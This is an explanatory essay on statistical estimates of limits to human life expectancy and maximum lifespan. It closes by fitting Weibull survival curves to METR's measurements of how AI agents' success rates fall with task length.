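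Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* recounts that Olshansky and colleagues thought it "highly unlikely" that average life expectancy would exceed 85 years. They also wrote that people aged 50 should not expect more than 35 further years on average, unless science learned to control the rate of ageing. Japanese women passed the 35-year limit in 1996. The arithmetic was sound, but calling the required reduction in death rates implausible, rather than just large, was a judgement, much like Dublin's.

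Their limit of 85 years for life expectancy at birth has held up better. In a 2001 paper, Olshansky and other co-authors defined it as the average for both sexes, with limits of 88 years for women and 81.2 for men. Lee (2001), in *Letter to the Editor on Olshansky, Carnes and Desesquelles*, cites their calculation that France would reach 85 in 2033 and Japan in 2035 if death rates kept falling as they had from 1985 to 1995. Life expectancy for Japanese women passed 85 soon after 2001, and Hong Kong's life expectancy for both sexes combined had reached about 85 by 2019.

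### The record line

For each year from 1840 to 2000, Oeppen and Vaupel identified the country where women had the highest life expectancy. Sweden held the record in 1840 with a little more than 45 years, and Japan held it in 2000 with almost 85. Norway, Iceland, New Zealand and others held it in between. The records lie close to a straight line (r² = 0.992) that rises by 0.243 years, or almost three months, per calendar year. For men, the slope is 0.222 (r² = 0.980).

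Oeppen and Vaupel chose the record because national trends can mislead. A country that starts late improves quickly while it catches up and then slows down, so someone watching only that country may think it is approaching a limit. If a limit were near, they argued, the record itself should be slowing, and it was not. They thought it reasonable to expect the line to continue, in which case record life expectancy would reach 100 in about six decades. For other countries, they proposed forecasting the gap to the record. American women had been one to ten years behind the record during the twentieth century, which gave a forecast of 92.5 to 101.5 years for 2070, compared with the U.S. Social Security Administration's 83.9.

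A good fit is weak evidence for the line. Ryder's line fitted almost as well, and it led to a ceiling at 85.6 years. The Swedish quadratic behind the 125-year limit also had an r² above 0.99. A better argument is that a mechanism exists that would produce a straight line. In a longer version of the paper, in *Perspectives on Mortality Forecasting*, edited by Bengtsson (2006), Oeppen and Vaupel note that in long-lived countries a steady fall in death rates of N per cent a year adds about N years to life expectancy per decade. This follows from the eight-year doubling. If death rates fall by 2.1 per cent a year, they halve in 33 years, and each halving adds eight years of life, so life expectancy rises by 0.24 years per year.

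Life expectancy will stay on the forecast line only if death rates keep falling by about 2 per cent a year at the ages when most people die, and that decline is not guaranteed.

Before 1950, the gains in life expectancy came mostly from lower death rates among the young, a source that runs out once few infants die. Oeppen and Vaupel answered that the trend had continued even after the source of the gains changed. In the second half of the century, the gains came mainly from people over 65. In Japan, women aged 65 could expect to live 13 more years in 1950 and 22 more by about 2000, and their chance of living to 100 rose from less than 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20.

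This is a strong argument against the view that progress would end once childhood diseases were controlled, but it does not show that the next source of gains will be as large as the last. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?* even disputes that life expectancy has risen in a straight line. On its reading of the historical data, the pace has changed with the causes of progress, and was slower when gains came from treating heart disease than from fighting infections.

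The line can also continue only if new countries keep taking the lead. In the volume that Bengtsson edited, Ronald Lee and Juha Alho argue that no country stays on it for long, because the trends of leading countries tend to bend downwards. Bengtsson suggests that a country that rises quickly benefits at first from having relatively few old people, who have survived harsh conditions and may each receive more care than the old in countries that developed earlier. This advantage disappears as the population ages.

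### Slower gains since 1990

In 2021 Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher maintained in *Demographic perspectives on the rise of longevity* that the rise of almost 2.5 years per decade had continued to the present. Three years later Olshansky and new co-authors reached a very different conclusion in *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the 21st Century*, after examining death rates and life expectancies from 1990 to 2019 in the eight longest-lived countries, Hong Kong and the United States. Life expectancy in the longest-lived populations had risen by an average of six and a half years, according to *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, a summary from Olshansky's university, UIC. But the pace fell from about 2.5 years per decade in 1990 to 1.5 in the 2010s, according to ABC News' *Don't expect human life expectancy to grow much more, researcher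 says*. The pace increased only in South Korea and Hong Kong, which had made their large gains late.

The result is more convincing because the countries were chosen for ranking highest in 2019. Such a group is likely to include some that had recently done unusually well, which should have made a slowdown harder to find.

Olshansky's group also calculated what would happen if nobody died before 50. Life expectancy would rise by at most a year and a half, about six years of progress at the pace of the record line, so any long continuation of the trend must come from people over 50 living longer. To show how much would have to change, the group constructed a scenario of radical life extension in which about one in five Japanese women would live past 120. In Hong Kong, the longest-lived population, only 12.8 per cent of girls born in 2019 are expected to reach 100.

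These figures come from period life tables. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) instead uses cohort life tables, which follow people born in the same year, for 23 high-income countries. Most members of the later cohorts are still alive, so the researchers completed their tables with six forecasting methods. In the leading countries, women's life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year between 1900 and 1938. For women born between 1939 and 2000, the forecasts put the increase at 0.22 to 0.29 years, a reduction of 37 to 52 per cent. If the earlier trend had continued, women born in 1980 would have lived to 100 on average, but in the forecasts no cohort born up to 2000 reaches that average.

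Demographic forecasts have often been too low, so Andrade and colleagues tested five of the methods on the cohorts of 1919 to 1938, whose life expectancy is already known. Some methods underestimated it. The widely used Lee–Carter method was off by 2.37 years on average, which is 79 per cent of the gap between its forecast for the next twenty cohorts and the old trend. The slowdown it predicts is therefore not much larger than its usual error. A newer smoothing method was off by only 0.36 years, or 13 per cent of the corresponding gap, and it also predicts a slowdown.

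The strongest evidence doesn't depend on a forecast, because it comes from ages that every cohort in the study has already lived through. In Switzerland, ages up to five account for 54 per cent of the slowdown, and ages up to twenty account for 70 per cent. Child mortality fell so fast in the early twentieth century that later cohorts could not repeat the gains. Even if death rates at older ages fell twice as fast as forecast, Swiss life expectancy would rise by 0.32 years per cohort, compared with 0.52 before.

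These results are less damaging to the record line than they look, because cohort and period life expectancy rise at different speeds. If death rates fell at the same steady rate at all ages, a period gain of 0.243 years per year would mean a cohort gain of about 0.32, since each generation also benefits from improvements later in its life. By the same conversion, the cohort forecasts of 0.22 to 0.29 equal period gains of 1.8 to 2.2 years per decade, compared with 2.4 for the record line. Much of the drop from 0.46 therefore reflects how exceptional the earlier gains were.

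### Regions that kept gaining

The most detailed defence of continued progress is from January 2026. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, divided 13 Western European countries, with about 400 million people, into 450 regions and calculated life expectancy in each from 1992 to 2019. They compared the top and bottom tenths of the regions, choosing them afresh each year, and also tracked the region that held the record. The gains, in days per year, were:

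| Regions | 1992–99 | 2000–09 | 2010–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, record region | 56 | 45 | 48 |
| Women, top tenth | 60 | 66 | 44 |
| Women, all regions | 72 | 68 | 40 |
| Women, bottom tenth | 94 | 75 | 39 |
| Men, record region | 64 | 85 | 96 |
| Men, top tenth | 90 | 97 | 77 |
| Men, all regions | 101 | 100 | 65 |
| Men, bottom tenth | 129 | 106 | 59 |

The slowdown was steepest in the regions with the lowest life expectancy, while the record regions kept gaining. Bonnet and colleagues take this as support for the view that life expectancy has not yet reached its limits. The figures for men fit that view fairly well. The record region gained 82 days a year over the whole period, compared with the 81 days a year implied by Oeppen and Vaupel's slope for men. For women, the record region gained a fairly steady 49 days a year, little more than half of the 89 days on the historical line.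 In the top tenth of regions, women's gains fell by a third between the 2000s and the 2010s.

The leading group's stability also depends on new regions replacing old ones. Bonnet and colleagues acknowledge that the regions that led in the 1990s have since slowed, as Lee and Alho would expect. Western inner London rose from 132nd in male life expectancy in 2005 to first in 2019. Some of that rise may reflect better health among existing residents, but a district that attracts well-paid professionals can also climb because healthier people move in.

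The ages at which progress slowed are a problem for the biological explanation. Olshansky attributes the slowdown to ageing, which medicine has not learned to slow, so one would expect it to appear first in the oldest people. In the European regions, women's risk of dying between 75 and 84 fell by 1.5 per cent a year in the 1990s and still fell by 1.4 per cent a year in the 2010s. Between 55 and 74, the annual decline shrank from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent, and in parts of Germany the risk increased. Bonnet and colleagues link the increase among western German women to a smoking epidemic that began later there than elsewhere. Deaths from smoking can slow a trend for decades, but they are not evidence of how long a body can last.

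### A slowdown without a number

Olshansky told TIME (2024) that he and his co-authors had predicted in 1990 that the rise would start to slow at the start of the twenty-first century. That was a good forecast, and better than Oeppen and Vaupel's straight line. If the record rose by 1.5 years per decade from 2002, it would be near 94 after six decades, not the 100 their line implies.

The slowdown gives much less support to the limits themselves. Japanese women passed the proposed limit of 35 remaining years at age 50 within six years of its publication, and the slowdown does not change that. It also does not show that the limit at birth is 85. Life expectancy rising by 1.5 years per decade would still eventually pass any fixed number, and the slower pace is compatible with a ceiling at 88, a ceiling at 95 or no ceiling. Olshansky called the 2024 results "a definitive yes" for the original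 hypothesis, but he also described the limit as "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall", which treatments for ageing itself might break. Andrade and colleagues decline to treat their forecasts as evidence for or against a biological limit.

Oeppen and Vaupel's history of broken limits is still a good reason to distrust the next proposed limit, but it is a weaker reason to expect gains to continue at the same pace, since it shows only that each past limit was too low. The European slowdown could also mislead forecasters. By the end of the data in 2019 it had lasted since about 2005, as long as the American plateau of about 1954 to 1968. Waldron describes how the trustees of the U.S. Social Security system extended the slow progress of the 1950s and 1960s, and in 1974 forecast a male life expectancy for 2000 that was five years too low. After the rapid gains of the 1970s, their 1980 forecast for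 women was 1.8 years too high.

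## Endpoints estimated from the oldest recorded deaths

Life expectancy can stall or keep rising whether or not there is an age that nobody can pass. To estimate such an endpoint directly, statisticians study the oldest recorded deaths using extreme-value theory, which insurers also apply to hurricanes and floods. Here, "Weibull" refers to a different formula from the one fitted to Swedish life tables, and its standard form includes an endpoint.

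### A Weibull family with an endpoint

Suppose someone notes the highest value in a sample, then in a larger sample, and so on. After suitable rescaling, the distribution of that highest value can settle into only three families. The Fréchet family has a long tail and no endpoint. The Gumbel family has a tail that thins out roughly exponentially, also without an endpoint. The reversed Weibull family stops at a finite value ω:

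P(M ≤ x) = exp(−((ω − x)/a)^k), for x below ω

Here M is the highest age in the sample, and a and k are positive constants. The right-hand side is the Weibull survival function applied to the gap between the record and the endpoint. Lifespans that follow the standard Weibull model have no endpoint, so their records confusingly belong to the Gumbel family rather than the Weibull family.

One record per sample uses very little of the data. Researchers therefore usually study everyone who lived past a high threshold age u. In the mid-1970s the mathematicians Balkema, de Haan and Pickands proved that, under mild conditions, the years lived beyond a high enough threshold approximately follow the generalized Pareto model:

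S(t) = (1 + γt/σ)^(−1/γ)

S(t) is the share of those who reached u that survive at least t more years, σ is a scale in years and γ is a shape. At γ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−t/σ). The hazard is simple:

h(t) = 1/(σ + γt)

The hazard falls with age if γ is positive and is constant if γ is zero. If γ is negative, the hazard rises and becomes infinite when t reaches −σ/γ, so the endpoint is u − σ/γ. Negative values of γ correspond to the reversed Weibull family.

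With u = 110 and σ = 1.44, a person of 110 has about even odds of surviving the next year, which is close to what verified deaths show. Three values of γ then give very different endpoints:

| Shape γ | Endpoint | Reach 111 | Reach 115 | Reach 120 | Reach 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 124.4 | 49% | 1 in 71 | 1 in 141,000 | none |
| −0.05 | 138.8 | 49% | 1 in 45 | 1 in 5,100 | 1 in 20 billion |
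| 0 | none | 50% | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1.1 million |

The three models differ by about one percentage point in the first year, and they differ clearly only at ages that hardly anyone reaches. Rootzén and Zholud estimated γ at −0.03 from 566 verified deaths above age 110, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.06. Every value of γ in the table lies inside that interval.

### The plateau near 115

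The best-known recent claim of a limit did not use this model. *Evidence for a limit to human lifespan* (Dong, Milholland and Vijg, 2016) examined the age of the oldest person to die each year in France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its data were 534 verified deaths above age 110 between 1968 and 2006, taken from the International Database on Longevity. The yearly maximum rose by 0.15 years per year up to 1994 and fell by 0.28 years per year from 1995, although the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Dong and colleagues estimated that the maximum had plateaued at 114.9 years and that the chance of anyone dying above 125 in a given year was less than 1 in 10,000. They concluded that the maximum human lifespan is fixed.

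But the expected yearly maximum age at death rises with the number of deaths. With a constant hazard and σ = 1.44, it is 113.3 years among 5 deaths and 116.0 among 35, and each doubling of the number of deaths adds about one year. With sixteen or seventeen deaths a year, it would be 114.9, the same as the observed plateau, even though a constant hazard implies no endpoint.

The database covers different countries in different years, so the number of deaths in it did not grow steadily. Rootzén and Zholud found that the decline in the yearly maximum age at death after 1995 followed a decline in the number of recorded deaths. The main gap, which Newman and Easteal (2017) identified in *The dynamic upper limit of human lifespan*, is the absence of data from France and the United States after 2003. Those two countries were home to 62 per cent of the verified people over 110 who were alive in 2007.

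Dong and colleagues also argued that improvements in survival peak around age 100 and then shrink. Newman and Easteal traced this pattern to rounding. The life tables give survivors per 100,000 births as whole numbers, so many entries at high ages are zero. The logarithm of zero is undefined, and the original analysis appears to have used the logarithm of one instead. That would overstate survival in earlier populations and make later gains look smaller. When Newman and Easteal removed the rounded zeros, the decline in gains disappeared.

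Their own alternative was less convincing. They extended the exponential rise in the yearly probability of death to the age at which that probability reaches 1, which they called the "maximum survivable age". This age exceeded 125 in some periods and has been rising since about 1956. James Vaupel and José Manuel Aburto, who refereed the paper, objected that this cut-off is arbitrary. An exponentially rising probability must eventually reach 1, so the method would yield a limit for any population.

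Milholland, Dong and Vijg (2018) replied in *The shortness of human life constitutes its limit* that the trend also weakened within single countries. The rise slowed in England and Wales and turned into a fall in France, although it continued in the United States. The French evidence is thin because it covers only nine years after the supposed break, and Jeanne Calment's death at 122 in the third year tilts the line downwards. In a second database, Newman and Easteal found a significant decline since 1995 (p = 0.03) that vanished when they left out only Calment (p = 0.9).

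### Many deaths at 95, few at 110

Three Dutch statisticians applied extreme-value theory to far more data. One of them, Laurens de Haan, had helped prove the theorem behind the generalized Pareto model. Tilburg University's *The oldest human does not get any older* (2017) gives their early estimates, based on 75,000 people who died in the Netherlands between 1986 and 2015 at age 94 or older. They estimated endpoints of 115.7 years for women and 114.1 for men, though the true values could lie just above 120. The published study, *Limits to human life span through extreme value theory* by Einmahl, Einmahl and de Haan (2019), covers about 285,000 deaths at 92 or older. It finds an upper limit for both sexes in all thirty years, with no trend over time, even though the number of people reaching 95 almost tripled.

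The estimates of 115.7 and 114.1 years are too low to be limits for the whole species, since Calment lived to 122. Milholland and colleagues cite 124 and 125 years as the highest endpoints in the larger study, and both exceed her age.

A large sample does little to locate the endpoint if few of the people in it reached the oldest ages. In *Human mortality at extreme age*, Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2020) note that 97 per cent of the Dutch sample had died by age 101, so the fit depends mainly on how mortality rises in the nineties. This matters because the generalized Pareto model treats the reciprocal of the hazard, 1/h, as a straight line, σ + γt, and the endpoint is the age at which that line reaches zero. In the Gompertz model, where the hazard rises exponentially, 1/h falls but flattens out and never reaches zero.

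If the hazard doubles every eight years, the tangent to this curve at any age reaches zero 11.5 years later. The tangent at age 95 gives an endpoint of 106.5, and the tangent at 105 gives 116.5, although a Gompertz population has no endpoint. Real estimates are higher because an actual fit uses a range of ages rather than a single point, and because human mortality at these ages doubles more slowly than every eight years. But an actual fit also tends to produce an endpoint when the threshold is low, and to move it upwards as the threshold rises.

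The Dutch deaths behave in this way. When Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021), in *Is there a cap on longevity?*, reanalysed them, the estimate of γ climbed steadily as they raised the threshold, and at 107 it appeared to be positive. They then pooled data from the Netherlands, Japan, Italy and the International Database on Longevity, and estimated one common endpoint from three thresholds:

| Threshold | Estimated endpoint | 95% confidence interval |
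|---|---|---|
| 105 | about 135 | 131 to 143 |
| 108 | about 147 | 133 to more than 180 |
| 110 | above 180, if finite | from about 131, with no visible upper bound |

Belzile and colleagues conclude that the hazard is roughly constant from about age 109. The lower confidence limits for an endpoint are near 130 years, and the best estimates usually indicate no endpoint. These results partly reflect a loss of information, because the sample halves with each year added to the age threshold. A very wide interval is therefore not evidence that life is unlimited.

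The lower bound is more informative. For the 2020 paper, the group simulated samples like the Italian, French and international ones, drawn from populations with known endpoints. A test on all three samples together would have detected an endpoint at 125 years 96 per cent of the time, one at 130 years 80 per cent of the time and one at 135 years 64 per cent of the time. The actual samples showed no sign of an endpoint, which is strong evidence against a limit near 125 and weaker evidence against one at 135. However, the simulations assume that the hazard starts rising towards its endpoint at the threshold. The test would probably miss a hazard that stayed flat until 118 and then rose sharply, as Wilmoth's warning about unobservable limits implies.

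### New register data from Belgium and the Netherlands

Robben and Kleinow (2026), in *Socio-demographic inequalities in the maximum human lifespan*, again found a finite endpoint, this time with better data. They used population registers that cover everyone aged 90 or older in Belgium and the Netherlands between 1995 and 2022. With a threshold of 100, they had 22,170 people in Belgium and 26,945 in the Netherlands. The estimated shape γ was −0.135 for Belgium and −0.114 for the Netherlands, with confidence intervals well below zero. They allowed σ to vary with sex, household, marital status and origin, so each combination has its own endpoint. The median endpoint is 117.6 years in Belgium and 117.7 in the Netherlands.

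The endpoint differs widely between groups. For a widowed woman of Belgian origin, it is 115.6 years if she was living in a care institution at 100 and 120.7 if she was living alone. For a woman who never married and lived alone, it is 123.3. Robben and Kleinow point out that living alone at 100 is partly a sign of good health, so it may not itself extend life. An endpoint that depends on health at 100 looks more like a summary of survival prospects than a limit for the species.

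The Belgian coefficients partly agree with the data on verified deaths above 110. For a widow who lived alone at 100, they imply a 48 per cent chance of surviving the year after her 110th birthday. At 115 the chance falls to 24 per cent, whereas Rootzén and Zholud found that the chance of survival did not change with age. Both estimates for age 115 rest on little data. Only 648 people in the Belgian registers were over 106 when last observed, and Rootzén and Zholud had nine people who lived past 115.

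A threshold of 100 is also lower than Belzile and colleagues consider reliable for extrapolation. As Robben and Kleinow raised the threshold from 98 to 102, the estimate of γ drifted upwards in both countries but stayed negative. An upward drift would be expected if mortality were still rising at 100 and levelled off later. The new study is therefore good evidence that mortality rises after 100, but much weaker evidence that it becomes infinite at 118.

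### Missing people and wrong ages

Even at the right ages, how a sample was collected can create or hide an endpoint. The International Database on Longevity mostly records people who died above age 110 within a set period, such as 1980 to 1999, a restriction statisticians call truncation. A woman who turned 110 in January 1998 is in such a sample only if she died before about 112, while a woman who turned 110 in January 1978 is in it only if she lived to at least 112.

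In a population of constant size the two errors would balance. But the number of people reaching 110 keeps growing, so more of them turn 110 near the end of the period than near the start, and the raw sample contains too many short survivals. The hazard then looks too high, and the fit may give a false endpoint. For the Japanese deaths, for example, Rootzén and Zholud get a limit of 116.0 years when they ignore truncation and no limit when they correct for it. In France the uncorrected fit errs in the other direction and gives a hazard that falls with age.

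The correction is to compare each person only with those who could have entered the sample. If f is the density of survival times beyond 110 and F(t) the probability of dying within t years, a woman who died after t years contributes

f(t) / (F(b) − F(a))

to the likelihood. Here a and b are the shortest and longest survival times that would have put her in the sample, given the date of her 110th birthday. The Dutch study grouped people by year of death and, as Belzile and colleagues object, did not make this correction. Robben and Kleinow did make one suited to their registers, so truncation does not explain their finite endpoint.

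Truncation can also produce a false downward trend. The French records that Belzile and colleagues used end in December 2017, before anyone born in 1910 had turned 108. A chart of the highest age at death by year of birth must therefore slope downwards for the most recent cohorts, however long their members eventually live.

Misreported ages usually bias the answer the other way, towards no limit. In the talk *Is there a limit to human longevity?*, Belzile describes Shigechiyo Izumi of Japan, who supposedly died at 120 but had the name of a dead brother and was probably 105. An Italian who died at 13 was first recorded as 113. Nearly half of the candidate records fail the checks. The review *Red zones* reports Saul Newman's related finding that recorded cases of people reaching 110 fell by 80 per cent when the United States introduced birth certificates.

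A few such errors matter much more at the highest ages. If the odds of surviving each year are even, only about one in 1,000 people who reach 110 will reach 120, so a single false record of a 120-year-old would double the count. The number of genuine survivors halves every year, but the number of errors may fall more slowly. Errors then make up a growing share of the sample and can make the hazard look flatter than it is. The case for a constant hazard therefore depends on careful checking of documents. Rootzén and Zholud used only the most thoroughly verified deaths. The pooled estimates include unverified Japanese records, but these cannot explain why there is no upper bound at threshold 110, because Japan is one of the few places where the data still give one.

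### Why almost nobody would reach 130 anyway

Rootzén and Zholud describe human life as "unlimited – but short". If the odds of surviving each year were even, about one 110-year-old in a million would reach 130, and one in a trillion would reach 150. *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* gives a similar calculation for Switzerland. If mortality stayed at the level of a 110-year-old, the longest-lived of 100,000 people would survive another 12 years, to about 122.

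Milholland and colleagues use these odds in their defence. They propose keeping the word "limit" for an age that nobody can pass, and using "effective limit" for an age at which the chance of survival falls below some chosen level. They say that, with these definitions, they largely agree with Rootzén and Zholud. The distinction is useful, but adopting it means giving up part of what Dong and colleagues claimed in 2016, because an effective limit is not fixed. If medicine raised the yearly chance of survival to 55 per cent, the age that one in a million reaches would rise from 130 to 133.

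The difference between an unlikely age and an impossible one matters a good deal to a researcher testing whether a limit exists, though hardly at all to someone planning a pension scheme. Rootzén and Zholud give two projections, about 3,000 and about 19,000, for the number of people in western Europe, North America and Japan who will die above age 110 between 2018 and 2042. If each of them has an even chance of surviving each year after 110, the chance that at least one reaches 130 is between 0.3 and 2 per cent, so waiting for someone to pass that age is no better a test than it was for the limit near 125.

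## Weibull survival curves fitted to AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task on its own by running programs and using other tools. Agents complete a smaller share of tasks as the tasks get longer. If task length replaces age, that falling share becomes a survival function, and Weibull curves fit it about as well as any other simple formula. The data come from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

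### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of METR's tasks are problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. To find out how long a task is, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an agent about six times on every task and fits a curve for the probability of success at each task length, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. With t for task length, the curve is

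S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The formula gives one half at t = h for any b, so h is the 50% time horizon. The constant b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, and statisticians call it log-logistic. METR (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/b), which makes the 80% horizon h × (1/4)^(1/b). Thomas Kwa and colleagues, who introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were about one fifth as long as 50% horizons.

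A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The agent's odds of success are about even across tasks of that length, but they vary from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

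### Five tasks of sixteen hours or more

METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had human timings for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, reached that region. METR reported a 50% horizon of "at least" 16 hours and warned that measurements in this range were "unstable and less meaningful". An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, raised a similar problem. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, but Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take that figure literally because the benchmark was nearly saturated (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

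| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

These intervals treat the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in those times. If METR's estimates of them were all off by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, and counting them would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

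### A half-life for AI agents

The philosopher Toby Ord was the first to treat METR's curves as survival curves, in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He proposed the simplest model, a constant hazard, in which the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with even odds of completing a one-hour task has a 25 per cent chance on a two-hour task and about 6 per cent on a four-hour task.

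Ord explained the exponential curve by treating a long task as a chain of subtasks. If an agent must succeed at every subtask, and each carries the same independent risk of failure, the probabilities of success multiply, so the chance of finishing the task falls exponentially as the chain gets longer. This would also mean that agents rarely recover from their mistakes.

The model has only one constant, so the 50% horizon determines all the others, and this can be tested. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR reported an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data.

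The human data did not fit a constant hazard. People succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would leave 6 per cent succeeding at 12 hours, but the observed share was above 20 per cent. Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing earlier failures. He also pointed out that the curve combines people of different ability. Even if each person had a constant hazard, the weaker ones would drop out first, and the combined curve would fall more slowly than an exponential.

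### A hazard that falls with task length

Gus Hamilton came to the METR data from a puzzle about cancer. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, yet it does not get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals have evolved better ways of suppressing errors. Hamilton (2026) asked whether larger AI models show anything similar, and replaced Ord's exponential with a Weibull curve:

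S(t) = exp(−(t/α)^κ)

The scale α is now a task length, and κ replaces β as the shape parameter. Ord's model is the special case κ = 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every AI model, with leading models between about 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for humans. Each doubling of task length lowers the hazard by 24 per cent at κ = 0.6 and by 35 per cent at κ = 0.37, whereas the risk of death in adults rises with age.

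Ord accepted the result within two weeks, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra constant always fits at least as well.

Hamilton found no correlation between κ and model size. Larger and newer models improved through the scale parameter, which stretched the whole curve towards longer tasks but left its shape much the same. He warned that the estimates rest on limited data, especially for early models that failed almost at once. Ord was puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had a very long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. This should have produced a lower κ, closer to the human value, but the fitted κ was similar to that of other agents.

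Some separate evidence supports a common shape. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) compared METR's method, which gives each AI its own steepness b, with a version that gives all 26 AIs the same one. The shared value predicted results on unseen tasks better on eleven of twelve measures. This does not prove that the steepness is identical, since a shared value can also predict better when there is too little data to estimate 26 separate ones.

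It is less clear what a falling hazard implies about agents. Hamilton reads it as a sign that they overcome problems as they go, so that an agent that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail later. But METR's data record whether an agent finished separate tasks of different lengths. They do not track its progress through a single task, the way a cohort study tracks people through life.

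Ord's argument about mixed human ability also applies to mixed task difficulty. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but half the tasks of any given length are hard for it, with a half-life of 4 hours, and half are easy, with a half-life of 64 hours. It will complete 73 per cent of 4-hour tasks, 45 per cent of 16-hour tasks and 25 per cent of 64-hour tasks. Between 4 and 16 hours, its success rate falls like a Weibull curve with κ of about 0.66, although the agent never becomes more reliable during any task.

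Tasks do differ in this way. GPT-5 consistently succeeded at some tasks and consistently failed at others of similar length. Nguyen and Fithian found that, across all the AIs, 83 per cent of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60 per cent expected if an agent's chances depended only on task length. Much of the gap between κ and 1 may therefore come from the mixture of tasks rather than from agents correcting their errors.

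The human value of 0.37 may be too high. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* notes that METR has given its human success rates little prominence because participants had poor incentives to complete long tasks. Better incentives would probably have raised success on those tasks and flattened the human curve further, so the gap between humans and AI agents could be larger than Hamilton found.

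### What a 16-hour horizon implies at other lengths

On a Weibull curve, the horizon for success rate p follows from the 50% horizon and the shape:

t(p) = t(50%) × (ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/κ)

For a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a success rate of 80 per cent, the bracket is 0.322. With κ = 1 the 80% horizon is 16 × 0.322, or 5.2 hours. With κ = 0.6 the bracket is raised to the power 1.67, which gives 0.151, and the 80% horizon is 2.4 hours. The same formula gives the other values:

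| κ | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success at 64 hours | Success at 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 minutes | 5.2 hours | 6% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 9 minutes | 4.5 hours | 9% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 50 seconds | 2.4 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 0.37 | 0.6 seconds | 45 minutes | 31% | 20% |

If two agents have the same time horizon, the one with the lower κ succeeds less often on short tasks and more often on long ones. An agent with a human-like κ and a 16-hour horizon would complete 80% of 45-minute tasks and 20% of tasks that take a person about a month.

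Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* reports an 80% horizon of just over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR puts the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. A 50% horizon of 16 hours implies a κ of about 0.68, well inside Hamilton's range, while one of 24 hours would imply 0.55.

However, the agreement does not independently confirm the Weibull model, because METR estimated both horizons from a single log-logistic curve with two constants. Kwa, in a note for METR on the method's limits, points out that better performance on very long tasks can even lower the estimated 80% horizon, because the curve flattens to fit them.

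The choice between the two formulas is also open. The Weibull fitted better for seven of the 14 AI models that Hamilton compared and the log-logistic for the other seven, while a combined analysis slightly favoured the log-logistic. The two curves nearly coincide between success rates of 20 and 80 per cent. Outside that range they diverge, and Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is one twentieth as long as the log-logistic's. He leans towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons. Kwa estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1 per cent of them faulty, whereas METR's whole suite had 228 tasks.

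### The lifespan recipe applied to AI agents

Neither Hamilton nor Ord derived a limit from these curves, and the comparison with lifespan limits is our own. In it, each new AI model corresponds to one year's life table in Weon and Je's Swedish series, and an endpoint would be a task length beyond which success is impossible.

A Weibull curve with a constant κ has no endpoint, and each new AI model only stretches it. The log-logistic curve has no endpoint either, and its tail is longer. The fitted hazard for agents also falls, which points away from a limit. The nearest equivalent in human life tables is early childhood, where Weon's varying exponent is about 0.5.

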